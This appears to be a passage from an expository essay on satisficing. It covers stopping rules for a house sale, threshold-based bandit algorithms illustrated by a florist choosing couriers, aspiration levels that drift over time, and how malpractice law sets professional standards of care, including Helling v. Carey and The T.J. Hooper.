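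In the house sale, suppose 100 offers arrive at no cost to the seller, evenly spread between $200,000 and $300,000. The seller doesn't know the range and can only compare each offer with earlier ones. He lets some go by, then takes the first that beats all of them. If none does, he takes the last offer.

| | Lets 37 offers go by | Lets 12 offers go by |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the highest offer | 37% | 26% |
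| Average price | $280,200 | $290,200 |
| Average number of offers seen | 74 | 38 |

The seller who lets only a dozen offers go by is less likely to get the highest one than a seller who follows the 37% rule, but he sells for $10,000 more on average and sees about half as many offers. He would do slightly better by letting nine go by. With 1,000 offers, he would get about $295,600 by letting a dozen go by and about $281,500 by following the 37% rule. Artinger and colleagues cite Todd and Miller's suggestion that people in experiments may stop sooner than the 37% rule requires because they have other goals, such as a higher average price or a shorter search. Someone who stops early may want a good result more than a chance at the best one.

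These rules work badly when the other side also has a choice. The astronomer Johannes Kepler considered eleven women after his first wife died in 1611. Friends persuaded him to propose to the fourth, but she turned him down because he had kept her waiting, and he married the fifth. In Todd and Miller's simulations of mutual choice, only the most sought-after people could use the 37% rule or Try a Dozen successfully. The rest did better with a threshold that took account of their own value to others, which they could estimate from early offers and rejections.

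### How far the result reaches

Under the conditions of the worked example, no search plan beats a well-chosen threshold on average. McMillan and Rothschild state this as a theorem for a searcher who pays a fixed cost to draw options at random from a known distribution with a finite average and spread. So in such cases, taking the first acceptable option doesn't in itself make the result mediocre. An optimiser with the same information would follow the same rule, and a satisficer does worse only if he sets a different threshold. Whether a seller who computes his threshold this way is still satisficing, or is optimising under another name, is a separate question.

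The theorem assumes that the seller's actions don't affect the offers he receives. In real sales, his asking price affects who turns up. *The Home Selling Problem*, which analyses the complete histories of 780 English house sales, assumes that fewer buyers come when the list price is higher. The seller must then set both the price he advertises and the lowest price he will accept, and he may need to revise them over time. A firm threshold can also change what buyers pay. In *Optimal Selling Strategies*, Riley and Zeckhauser show that a seller who meets buyers one at a time, and can commit to a selling strategy, does best to quote each buyer a single take-it-or-leave-it price.

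The seller must also know his costs and be able to express everything he cares about in the same units, though Simon doubted that people generally can. He thought one could speak of an "optimal degree of persistence" in searching only if the seller had such knowledge.

The most serious limit is that the seller must know how offers are distributed. If he doesn't, he also learns about the market from each offer, and the best plan may not be a threshold. Suppose he thinks he is probably in the ordinary market, where offers run from $200,000 to $300,000, but might be in a boom town where every buyer bids either $310,000 or $600,000, with equal probability. If the first offer is $290,000, he knows he is in the ordinary market and should accept. If it is $310,000, he knows he is in the boom town and should refuse, because it takes only two more offers on average to get a bid of $600,000. He should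 therefore accept the lower offer but refuse the higher one, which he could not do by following a single threshold.

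## What if nobody knows in advance what is attainable?

The house seller may not have known the market, but he could see what each offer was worth. Many other options have to be tried repeatedly before a chooser knows how good they are. Suppose a florist hires a courier every day and can choose among three firms. Ash delivers on time on 90% of days, Birch on 70% and Cedar on 40%. The florist doesn't know these figures and can learn about a firm only by hiring it.

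Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown chances of paying out and must decide which to play next. If he keeps to the machine with the best record so far, he may miss a better one, but testing the others may waste his coins. The florist has the same problem every morning. For her, an on-time delivery counts as 1 and a late one as 0.

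Suppose she will settle for any firm whose on-time rate meets a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 60%, both Ash and Birch are good enough. She might try Birch first, find that it is on time about 70% of the time, and look no further. She would then get 0.2 fewer on-time deliveries a day on average than with Ash, or 200 fewer over 1,000 days. If the threshold is 80%, only Ash is good enough, so a satisficer and an optimiser are looking for the same firm. If the threshold is 95%, which is unattainable, every firm's record will eventually fall short and she will never settle on one. The 80% threshold is the best of the three, but she would have to know the firms' rates to see that.

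### Scoring options against the threshold

*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) analyses a simple rule for such problems, called risk-sensitive satisficing. The chooser gives each option a score of n(E − A), where n is the number of times she has tried it, E is its average payoff so far and A is the threshold. She then takes the option with the highest score. For the florist, a firm's score is its number of on-time deliveries minus the number that would have just met the threshold.

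Suppose she has the following records after twenty days.

| Firm | Days hired | Days on time | Score with threshold of 80% | Score with threshold of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 3 | 2 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Birch | 12 | 9 | −0.6 | +1.8 |
| Cedar | 5 | 2 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

After these twenty days, the firm she hires next depends on her threshold. If it is 80%, she hires Ash, although Birch has the better record, because no firm has met the threshold yet and three days are weak evidence against Ash. If it is 60%, she hires Birch, which has passed the test more often than Ash.

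Each further hire changes a firm's score, on average, by the firm's true on-time rate minus the threshold. With a threshold of 60%, Birch's score rises by an average of 0.1 a day, so she will probably stay with it. With a threshold of 80%, its score falls by an average of 0.1 a day, and sooner or later she goes back to Ash.

In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) replace n with each option's share of all trials, which doesn't change the ranking. They show that the rule amounts to estimating an option's quality as a weighted average of its record and the threshold. The smaller an option's share of trials, the closer its estimate is to the threshold. So if the florist stops hiring Cedar, her estimate of it moves back towards the threshold as she hires the others, even though she still remembers all its late deliveries.

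With a threshold of 95%, each firm's score falls every day she hires it, by 0.05 for Ash, 0.25 for Birch and 0.55 for Cedar. Since she always hires the firm with the highest score, she divides her days in inverse proportion to these drops. She hires Ash about 77% of the time, Birch 15% and Cedar 7%, and loses about 66 on-time deliveries in 1,000 days, a third of what she would lose by staying with Birch. If she instead picked a firm at random whenever she was dissatisfied, she would lose about 233. The damage from an unattainable threshold therefore depends heavily on how the chooser searches when no option satisfies her.

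### A threshold between the two best options

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call a threshold midway between the best and second-best options "optimal". For the florist, it is 80%. They argue that total regret then stays below a fixed limit, however many times she chooses. (Regret is the total shortfall from always having taken the best option.)

They argue that once the florist is mostly hiring Ash, Ash's lead over the other firms grows in proportion to the number of days, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. The chance that luck will put another firm ahead therefore shrinks exponentially, and the expected total number of mistakes is finite. For each inferior option, that total is at most ½ + 4σ²/(p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the payoff rates of the two best options and σ² is the larger of the payoff variances of the best option and the inferior one. This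 limit is 21.5 days for Birch and 24.5 for Cedar, which keeps the florist's regret to at most about 17 deliveries. A florist stuck with Birch would lose that many in 83 days.

The proof is not fully rigorous because, as Tamatsukuri and Takahashi acknowledge, it treats some random quantities as fixed and some trials as independent when they are not. They checked the limit on regret in simulations, averaging 1,000 runs each time, and regret stayed below it even when the two options gave a reward 50.1% and 49.9% of the time.

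A chooser with no prior knowledge can't match this. Her regret must keep growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trials, because she can never be sure enough of the best option to stop testing the others. The satisficer does better because her threshold contains information that the optimiser lacks. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call using such a threshold a type of "cheating", since people usually don't know the values of the two best options.

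They suggest finding out by having several choosers work in parallel, each with a higher threshold than the last. If the chooser with a threshold of 85% finds a satisfactory option and the one with 95% doesn't, the best option probably lies between the two. In *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing*, Minami, Kono and Takahashi (2021) suggest taking the threshold from an outside goal, such as a business target. They compare this to telling students an exam's pass mark so that they can study more efficiently. But an outside goal reflects what the florist needs rather than what couriers can do, so if her customers expect 95%, her threshold is still unattainable.

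### When regret gives the wrong verdict

Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, measure a satisficer's losses against her own threshold. Each day she hires a firm whose true rate is below the threshold, they count the difference as a loss. On other days they count no loss, even if another firm would have been much better. They call the total "satisficing regret", but "threshold shortfall" is harder to confuse with regret in the usual sense.

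The two measures can give opposite verdicts on 1,000 days of hiring the same firm.

| Firm hired every day | Threshold | Threshold shortfall | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 60% | 0 | 200 |
| Birch | 80% | 100 | 200 |
| Ash | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Ash | 95% | 50 | 0 |

The florist who hires Birch with a threshold of 60% has a perfect record by her own standard but a poor one by the critic's. With a threshold of 95%, the florist who hires Ash falls short of her standard every day, even though she could not have done better. Proving that threshold shortfall stays small therefore doesn't show that satisficing avoids mediocrity unless the threshold is high. Shinriki and colleagues mainly use regret in their comparisons, to judge satisficing and optimising methods on the same scale.

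Michel and colleagues designed a method, Sat-UCB, that does reasonably well whether or not the threshold is attainable. The florist hires a firm whose record meets the threshold, if there is one. If there isn't, she picks at random among the firms that might still meet it once she allows for bad luck. If no firm could plausibly meet it, she switches to UCB1, a standard optimising method that adds an allowance for uncertainty to each firm's average and picks the firm with the highest total.

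Michel and colleagues prove that if the best option exceeds the threshold, the total shortfall has a fixed upper limit. If it doesn't, regret grows only logarithmically, as it does with UCB1. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), had already contrasted bounded losses for some kinds of satisficing with logarithmic losses for maximising. The 2017 journal version also claimed that shortfall from a threshold on average payoff must grow logarithmically. Michel and colleagues found that the proof wrongly assumed the chooser has to identify every option above the threshold, when one is enough.

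A fixed limit can still be very high. With Sat-UCB, it is about 26 deliveries for a threshold of 60%, 376 for 80% and 47,600 for 89%. The limit rises steeply as the threshold approaches the 90% of Ash, the best option, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between them. A low threshold gives the florist a strong guarantee, but of a result she may not value much. These are worst-case figures, and Michel and colleagues don't know whether dividing by the squared gap is necessary.

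The experiments used twenty options with average payoffs from 0 to 0.95 and a threshold of 0.8, which four options met. UCB1 kept testing poor options, so its total shortfall from the threshold kept growing, while Sat-UCB settled on a satisfactory option and its shortfall levelled off. With the threshold raised to 1, above every option's average, Sat-UCB usually had slightly more regret than UCB1, especially early on.

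### When the options change

These guarantees assume that the firms' on-time rates never change. Suppose the florist uses the scoring rule with a threshold of 80% and has hired Ash for 1,000 days, and Ash's score is now about +100. If Ash then loses its best drivers and its on-time rate drops to 40%, the score falls by about 0.4 a day, so she will keep hiring Ash for about 250 days before the score even reaches zero. She would notice sooner if she looked only at recent weeks, but then she would also abandon good firms after a run of bad luck.

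Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026) prove in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* that the fixed limit generally no longer holds after even a single change at an unknown time. Even if some option always exceeds the threshold, the worst-case shortfall must grow with the logarithm of the number of trials. If the florist knew when the changes happened, she could start afresh each time, and her shortfall would grow only with the number of changes. Zhang and colleagues also find that the fixed limit still holds if one option stays above the threshold throughout and no satisfactory option ever becomes unsatisfactory.

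Other researchers have extended the results to harder choices. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, consider linked decisions, where each action affects the situation the chooser faces next. They again obtain a fixed limit on shortfall if the threshold is attainable and ordinary bounds on regret if it isn't. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* deals with continuous options, such as a price that can take any value in a range. Some prices may then miss the threshold by almost nothing, which makes the earlier guarantees useless because they depend on a clear gap. The paper offers a method called SELECT for such cases.

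*Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026) applies satisficing to wireless networks, where a transmitter must reach a target data rate for several users. If no setting can reach the target, the method almost always falls back on an optimising procedure, and its regret grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) adds limited resources that each trial may use up. Its bound on the loss per trial weakens as the scarcest resource shrinks relative to the number of trials.

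### Lowering a threshold that is too high

A chooser who can't tell whether her threshold is attainable may do better to adjust it as she learns. Shinriki and colleagues simulated eight options with random chances of paying out and averaged the regret over 1,000 runs. With the midpoint threshold, the scoring rule had less regret than an experimental variant of Sat-UCB. They then raised the threshold to 1.0, which an option could meet only by paying out every time, and the scoring rule's regret grew at a constant rate. When they lowered the threshold in response to the evidence, regret fell below that of both the fixed rule and the Sat-UCB variant.

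Their adjustment starts with the option that has the best record. For every other option, it measures how strong the evidence is that the option isn't better than the leader. It then sets the threshold above the leader's average, by a margin that shrinks as this evidence accumulates. Suppose Ash has been on time 90% of the time and Birch 70%, and the florist has already ruled out Cedar. The threshold falls from 100% to about 95.5% if Birch's record covers ten days, and to about 90.2% if it covers thirty. So the florist remains dissatisfied while Birch might still be better, and then settles on Ash.

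Shinriki and colleagues have not proved that the adjusted rule keeps regret bounded, and they tested it only on options that pay 0 or 1 with fixed probabilities. Still, their result supports Simon's suggestion to start high and adjust. A chooser who sets her threshold too high will learn this from her disappointments, but if she sets it too low, she may be satisfied at once and never learn what she missed.

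Used-car dealers set prices in much this way. They have to find their own threshold, since no experimenter assigns them one. Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer analysed the pricing of 628 dealers and found that 97% used some form of satisficing. Most set the initial price in the middle of the range for comparable cars. If a car hadn't sold after 24 days, they lowered the price by about 3%.

A dealer who follows this pattern might advertise a car at €20,000, cut the price to €19,400 after 24 days, and to about €18,800 after another 24. The rule explains the "cheap twin paradox", in which two nearly identical cars can stand side by side at different prices because one arrived earlier and the dealer has already reduced its price.

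The dealers' habits don't prove that 24 days and 3% are the best figures. But the typical dealer takes his starting price from the market, so an ordinary price cut doesn't mean he has low standards. If every car needs three or four cuts, he has reason to think he is starting too high.

### Adjusting several thresholds

A house buyer with separate thresholds for size, travel time and garden needs to know which one to change. The German economist Reinhard Selten developed a theory of how people decide this without combining their goals into a single score. The buyer needs an order of urgency, which determines the goal she would most like to raise next, and a "retreat variable", the goal she would lower first.

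Suppose she wants 90 square metres and a journey of at most thirty minutes. If such houses are available and travel time is her most urgent goal, she next asks for twenty-five minutes. If that is unattainable, she goes back to thirty minutes and tries to raise her next most urgent goal, perhaps by asking for 95 square metres. If no house meets her original thresholds and size is her retreat variable, she lowers the size to 85 square metres and tries again. She stops when she can't make any threshold stricter without relaxing another.

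The buyer only has to know which goal to raise or lower next, but her final choice can depend on the goals she started with and how much she changed them at each step. Two buyers with the same tastes might end up with different houses, and the procedure gives neither of them a way to compare the results.

### Realistic but ambitious

In *Case Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler describe a way of adjusting a single threshold that eventually leads to the best option. To explain why the threshold should move, they imagine a parent who can choose a child's threshold and cares about both how well the child does and how happy the child is. The child is constantly frustrated and discards good choices if the threshold is too high, but settles for worse choices than necessary if it is too low.

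They call an adjustment rule "realistic" if the new threshold is almost always an average of the old one and the best average performance so far. Suppose the florist starts with a threshold of 100% and each day moves it a tenth of the way towards the best firm's record. If that record stays at 90%, the threshold will be about 93.5% after ten days and will keep approaching 90%. A bad week with Cedar doesn't lower the threshold, because only the best record counts.

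A realistic rule can still miss the best option. If the florist starts at 50% and has only tried Birch, the best record she knows is about 70%. Her threshold rises towards 70%, and she may hire Birch for a long time before she discovers Ash. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore also require the rule to be "ambitious", which it can be in two ways. The chooser can start with a threshold so high that every option disappoints her and she tries them all repeatedly before it comes down. Or she can keep setting the threshold a fixed amount above the best record, rarely but without ever stopping. Even Ash then becomes unsatisfactory for a while, so she tests the other firms again.

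With a high enough starting threshold, the chooser will almost certainly end up taking only options with the highest expected payoff. The published abstract of *Case-Based Optimization* reports that occasionally raising the threshold has the same effect. She doesn't need to know the payoffs in advance in either case. However, the result requires that she face the same problem repeatedly, with each payoff independent of earlier ones and the underlying chances fixed. It also concerns only the long run, so it would still hold if a florist took 10,000 days to reach the best firm, which may be longer than her career.

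Guerdjikova (2008) shows that the result generally fails if the options resemble one another, so that experience with one affects the chooser's view of the rest. A shopkeeper who has sold jam at £4 a jar will have some idea of how it would sell at £4.10. Under one natural way of modelling resemblance, a chooser following Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule ends up choosing only options at the extremes of the range, such as the lowest or highest price. Guerdjikova restores the result, but only by changing both the measure of resemblance and the rule for adjusting the threshold.

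### Optimal in some problems, sensible in others

Bendor, Kumar and Siegel (2009), in *Satisficing: A 'Pretty Good' Heuristic*, model satisficers with explicit thresholds who choose alone or alongside others. They find that satisficing can lead to optimal long-run behaviour in one class of problems and leads to sensible but suboptimal behaviour in all others.

A simple version of the florist's problem shows how both outcomes can arise. Suppose she judges each delivery on its own and keeps no records. If the courier is on time, she hires it again, and if it is late, she switches to one of the other two firms at random. She is three times as likely to switch away from Birch as from Ash, and six times as likely to switch away from Cedar. In the long run she therefore hires Ash two-thirds of the time, Birch two-ninths and Cedar one-ninth, and 80% of her deliveries arrive on time. That is better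 than the 67% she would get by choosing at random every day, but worse than the 90% she would get from Ash alone.

If Ash were always on time, the same rule would be optimal in the long run, because she would eventually reach Ash and never have a reason to leave. With the same threshold, she repeatedly leaves even the best firm if it is sometimes late, because she reacts to single results. She could avoid this by judging firms on their average records, which takes more memory and patience.

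### How a threshold sinks

Gilboa and Schmeidler's threshold depends on the best option's record. Many people and organisations instead adjust their thresholds to their own recent results, which can make almost any decline acceptable.

Suppose the manager of a courier firm sets an on-time target each year. He starts at 90%, and each new target is halfway between the old target and the latest result.

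| Year | Target | Result | Target met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 88% | no |
| 2 | 89.0% | 84% | no |
| 3 | 86.5% | 80% | no |
| 4 | 83.3% | 80% | no |
| 5 | 81.6% | 82% | yes |
| 6 | 81.8% | 78% | no |
| 7 | 79.9% | 80% | yes |

In year seven, the manager is satisfied with 80%, the same result that disappointed him in years three and four. The market has not changed, and he may never have noticed lowering his standards, because each new target was a reasonable compromise between the old one and experience.

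A steady decline can go unnoticed. Suppose results fall by two percentage points every year. Each year the manager halves the existing gap between target and result by adjusting the target, and the decline adds two points, so the gap grows towards four points but never reaches four. If he investigates only when results fall at least five points short of the target, he will never investigate, even if the on-time rate falls from 85% to 45%.

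Critics who say a satisficer's threshold sinks to whatever he can easily get are right about this manager. The house seller with a deadline planned his reductions in advance, and the dealers adjust to a market price they don't set, but the manager treats his own poor performance as evidence of what is attainable, though it may only show that he is running the firm badly.

### Taking the threshold from other people's results

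In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March proposed that an organisation's target depends on its previous target, its own past results and the results of comparable organisations. Suppose the manager gives these weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter, and rival firms are on time 90% of the time. With the same results as before, his target would be 85.8% in year five and 85% in year seven, and he would miss both. If his results then stayed at 80%, his target would settle at 85%, halfway between his performance and his rivals'. He would remain dissatisfied and have good reason to find out what the other firms do differently.

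This protection depends on how good the comparison is. If the whole industry declines to 80%, the manager's target will fall too. If his rivals deliver in cities and he serves scattered mountain villages, their 90% may be unattainable for him. He also has to give his rivals' results enough weight. If he gave them a tenth of the weight he gives his own, they would hold his target at only about 81%.

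The economist Huw Dixon modelled an economy of many markets, each with two competing firms, in which comparison with others pushes performance up. In the long run, every firm must aim for at least the average profit across the whole economy. A firm that meets its threshold carries on as before, and one that falls short tries something else.

Suppose each firm can charge a high or a low price. If both firms in a market charge the high price, each earns 10. If both charge the low price, each earns 6. If they charge different prices, the firm with the low price earns 12 and the firm with the high price earns 2. Each firm would gain by undercutting its rival, so ordinary economic reasoning predicts that both will charge the low price.

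Two firms that both charge the high price have no reason to change, because the average profit in the economy can't exceed 10. A firm earning 2 is always below average and experiments. Firms earning 6 are below average as soon as any other market does better, so they experiment too, and sometimes both happen to switch to the high price at the same time. They then stay there. As this happens in more markets, the average rises and the remaining firms become more dissatisfied. Eventually almost every market has two firms charging the high price, as if they had agreed to collude, though no firm has planned it or even tried to maximise its profit. (If every firm in the economy started at 6, none would be below average and nothing would change.)

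Satisficing has led the firms to the highest joint profit they could have had. Their customers pay the high price in every market, because the threshold is based only on profit.

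## Can a professional standard of care set the threshold?

The firms in Dixon's model judge themselves by one another's profits, which leaves their customers worse off. A surgeon also takes her threshold from others in her profession, but it exists to protect the patient, and a court can hold her to it. A defender of satisficing can use this difference to argue against the charge of mediocrity.

Suppose the surgeon has removed a gall bladder and is checking for bleeding before she closes the wound. She satisfices by stopping once the wound has stayed dry for as long as surgeons think necessary. The house seller may lower his threshold on Thursday because he is sick of showing people round, and if that is a mistake, he loses the money himself. The surgeon may be just as tired, but she can't decide to accept a little bleeding, because a mistake would harm the patient, who is asleep and has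 no say. An engineer checking the roof beams of a school has the same duty to the children who will sit under them.

A professional standard of care gives a reason for a high threshold. It also keeps the threshold from sinking when a surgeon gets tired or discouraged, because she cannot change it. How far this answers the charge that satisficing means accepting mediocrity depends on how the profession sets the standard and how high it is.

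### How the law fixes the level

American courts have argued about this for a century, mostly in cases against doctors. A patient who sues must prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care. In most other trades, jurors ask what a reasonable person would have done, and common practice is only evidence of that. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, writes that the same rule applied to doctors in 1900. As doctors' social standing rose, courts let them set their own standard, so a doctor who followed the profession's customs was not negligent. Judges and scholars defended this by arguing that lay jurors can't assess medical technique and that doctors put their patients' interests before their own income.

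Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons*, distinguishes two terms that courts had sometimes confused. The standard of the profession is the skill and knowledge that its members ordinarily exercise, while the standard of care is the legal test for negligence. Under the custom rule, the two usually coincide. Peizer describes exceptions when expert witnesses testify that the customary method is itself faulty, or when the fault is so plain that anyone can see it. A surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient can't excuse himself by showing that surgeons customarily rely on nurses to count the sponges.

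Doctors often disagree about treatment, so there may be no single customary option. According to LSU Law, a legal site at Louisiana State University, a doctor can defend an unusual treatment by showing that a respectable minority of practitioners accepts it. Jurors may even decide that the minority was right and that a doctor who followed the majority was negligent. The respectable minority rule resembles satisficing because several treatments can meet the standard and nobody has to rank them.

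Many states now judge doctors by what a "reasonable physician" should do in the circumstances, rather than by what most doctors customarily do. Peters counted twelve jurisdictions that had expressly rejected reliance on custom by 2000 and nine more that had endorsed the reasonable physician standard, together about 40% of the states. One practical reason for the change is that expert witnesses seldom know what share of doctors would have acted as the defendant did. One physician-lawyer suggested that finding out would take a national survey.

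In 2024, members of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, voted to approve a new statement of malpractice law, according to the Institute's *Torts Medical Malpractice*. Courts often cite these statements, called "Restatements", but don't have to follow them. Section 5 requires providers to use the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. According to UNLV Law's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, custom informs this standard but does not determine it. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, an article in the Journal of the American Medical Association, says jurors can sometimes override customary practice if it falls short of contemporary standards.

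What doctors regard as competent can differ from what they do. Suppose 80 out of 100 eye surgeons skip a certain check because they are busy, but 90 would say that a competent surgeon makes it. A surgeon who skips the check would meet a standard based on custom but not the standard in section 5.

The drafters struggled to decide how much weight to give custom. Peters, who advised them, reports that custom presumptively set the standard in an early draft, and that lawyers on the patients' side objected fiercely. Under the compromise of January 2024, the comments describe prevailing practice as usually competent, but the final test is what other professionals regard as competent.

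Section 5 also adjusts the threshold for circumstances such as the patient's condition, the state of medical knowledge and the resources available. A country clinic with no scanner therefore faces a different standard from a city hospital with three, and hospitals may relax their standards further when resources run out. A doctor's promises also count, so a surgeon who advertises exceptional skill may have to meet a higher threshold. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) lists these circumstances and notes that by March 2025 no court had examined the new Restatement in a reported opinion.

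### Minimum, typical and best practice

"Good enough" in a profession can refer to the legal minimum, typical practice or best practice, and these may differ widely. Peters gives the example of diabetes treatment, where typical practice was well below best practice even though doctors did not dispute what best practice was. Fifteen years after a major study had shown that strict control of blood sugar reduces long-term complications, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year.

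Suppose the recommended number is four tests a year, the typical doctor orders two, and most doctors would agree that a competent doctor orders at least three.

| Tests ordered | Under a custom standard | Under section 5 | Against best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | fails | falls short |
| 2 | passes | fails | falls short |
| 3 | passes | passes | falls short |
| 4 | passes | passes | meets it |

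Doctors who order two, three or four tests can all claim to have met a professional standard in at least one sense. The minimum under section 5 is higher than typical practice in this example, but it will more often be lower, because many doctors do more than competence requires.

Courts have often described the standard as the skill of the "average" practitioner, and New Jersey's model instructions to jurors still do. This can't work if taken literally, because half of all medical care would then be malpractice by definition, as Moffett and Moore point out in *The Standard of Care*, a legal guide for emergency doctors.

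If ten surgeons have complication rates from 1% to 10% and the standard is the median, the five with the highest rates fail. If those five improve until all ten have rates between 1% and 5%, the median falls too, and about half fail again. However good surgeons become, they can never all pass. Fewer may fail if the standard is the arithmetic average. For example, if nine surgeons have a rate of 2% and the tenth has 12%, the average is 3% and only the tenth is worse. A fixed level of competence avoids the problem because everyone can reach it.

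A professional standard of care has to be below the profession's average if most practitioners are to meet it comfortably. This partly supports the critic, since a surgeon who only just meets the standard is probably worse than most of her colleagues.

### How low is the minimum?

The legal minimum can be very low. In *Hall v. Hilbun*, a 1985 Mississippi case that Moffett and Moore recount, a surgeon operated on a woman for a blocked bowel, saw her in the recovery room and went home. She was in pain all night and had abnormal vital signs, but nobody called him, and he had left no instructions about when to call. She died in the morning. The surgeon lost on appeal, but the chief justice described a doctor's duty as "minimally sound medical judgment" and "minimally competent care". Moffett and Moore present this as good news for doctors. But ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians, concludes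 from the same wording and from estimates of diagnostic error that a typical clinician who gives minimally competent care will routinely make mistakes, and that only luck and context keep those mistakes from doing serious harm.

The duty also covers what a doctor does rather than how the patient fares. In a 2001 case, *Johnston v. St. Francis Medical Center*, doctors failed to recognise a bulging artery in a 79-year-old man until he was close to death. The bulge was obvious on his X-ray once they knew what to look for. All but one of the experts thought the diagnosis difficult, and the court refused to judge the doctors by hindsight. Like the choir that bought the second piano, the doctors had to decide with the information they had.

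Weak enforcement may lower the threshold further. Peters cites research in which doctors won about half of the jury trials that independent medical experts thought the patient should have won. He uses the figure to reassure doctors that jurors treat them fairly, but it also means a doctor can often fall below the standard without losing in court.

The defender therefore shouldn't equate the surgeon's threshold with the legal minimum, because her hospital, a guideline or her own conscience can set her threshold higher. The legal minimum still prevents the kind of slow decline that happened under the courier manager, who lowered his target every time he missed it, provided the minimum doesn't drop when everyone's habits get worse.

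### When a whole trade lags

In March 1928, two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, set out from Norfolk, Virginia, each towing three barges. They passed a harbour of refuge at the mouth of Delaware Bay around midnight in fair weather. The wind rose to a gale the next day, and each tug lost a barge. The evening before, a weather station had broadcast a forecast of worsening winds, but neither tug had a working radio, because the masters' private sets were broken. Four other tows had already taken shelter that afternoon, and those of their masters who testified had heard the morning forecast or something like it.

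In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tug owner pointed out that few companies supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this defence. He wrote that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts must in the end decide what care requires. A reliable radio was cheap, and tugs hauling heavy barges strung out over half a mile could do little once a storm had caught them.

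Lawyers cite the case for the principle that a trade can't set its own standard, but Hand's remark about a whole calling went further than the case needed. He found that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since one company supplied them and the others left the matter to their crews. He could have ruled more narrowly that the company with radios was right and the others were too slack.

Peters thinks medicine has lagged in this way. For decades, cancer surgeons prevented clinical trials of the radical mastectomy, a disfiguring removal of the breast and surrounding tissue, because they were so sure it worked. Peters calls the operation worthless. He also reports delays of up to ten years in adopting undisputed improvements, and studies in which nearly half of doctors did not follow clinical guidelines. A standard of care based on custom protects all of these doctors. The Wisconsin Supreme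 Court affirmed a decision in 2017 that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

Typical practice can also involve doing too much. Peters points to the overuse of hysterectomies, heart bypasses and caesarean sections, and to studies in which doctors who owned a laboratory or X-ray facility ordered far more tests than doctors who didn't. A threshold based on typical practice will reflect financial motives as well as medical judgment.

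A standard based on what peers regard as competent gives patients some protection against skimping and overtreatment, because doctors may recognise when they are doing either. It gives much less protection against sincere mistakes. Most cancer surgeons would presumably have called the radical mastectomy competent care, so a patient challenging it would have needed experts willing to disagree and evidence from trials that the profession had prevented.

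### When a court sets the bar

A court that rejects a profession's standard as too low may set its own too high. In 1959, eye doctors fitted Barbara Helling with contact lenses for short-sightedness. From 1963 she returned repeatedly with complaints that they attributed to the lenses. In October 1968, one of them, Thomas Carey, measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, a disease in which rising pressure destroys the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or more.

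In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), experts on both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 of them had it. The doctors being sued won at trial and on appeal, but the Supreme Court of Washington reversed the decision and held them negligent as a matter of law, leaving a jury to decide only the damages. The court reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and fairly cheap, and that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40.

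This reasoning leaves out the comparison in the house seller's stopping condition, between the value of one more offer and its cost. Suppose each test costs $5. Doctors would have to test about 25,000 people under 40 to find one case, which would cost $125,000. Over 40, where Carey put the rate at 2% to 3%, they would need at most 50 tests, costing $250. If one healthy patient in a hundred also has a misleadingly high reading, doctors would send about 250 healthy people under 40 for further tests for each case they found. Many people would think $125,000 a fair price for saving someone's sight, so the calculation doesn't prove the judges wrong. But an equal right to protection would also apply to a disease that affects one person in 25 million, so it gives doctors no point at which to stop testing.

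Justice Utter, in a separate opinion that two other judges joined, thought it illogical to call doctors negligent when they had taken all the usual precautions. He preferred to make them pay without blaming them, because a harmless test could have prevented the loss and the patient should not have to bear it. On this view, the case decides who pays for a rare misfortune, and doctors need not treat it as a judgment about whether their threshold was too low.

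Doctors seem to have treated it as one anyway. Moffett and Moore report that doctors began to offer the test to all patients, which raised costs without reducing disease. They cite a commentary by Kelly and Manguno-Mire (2008), *Helling v. Carey, Caveat Medicus*, which calls the case a "frightful reminder" of what can happen when courts craft their own medical standards. The claim about costs needs better evidence because it comes second-hand from a critic.

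The state legislature responded in 1975. Its original bill would have restored the old rule by measuring doctors against the skill and care "practiced" by others in the profession. The version that passed replaced "practiced" with "possessed". In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), a majority of the Supreme Court of Washington relied on that word to hold that the *Helling* rule still applied. It reasoned that doctors at the eye clinic possessed the skill to do further glaucoma tests, whether or not they customarily did them. Justice Dolliver objected that the legislature had plainly meant to abolish the rule.

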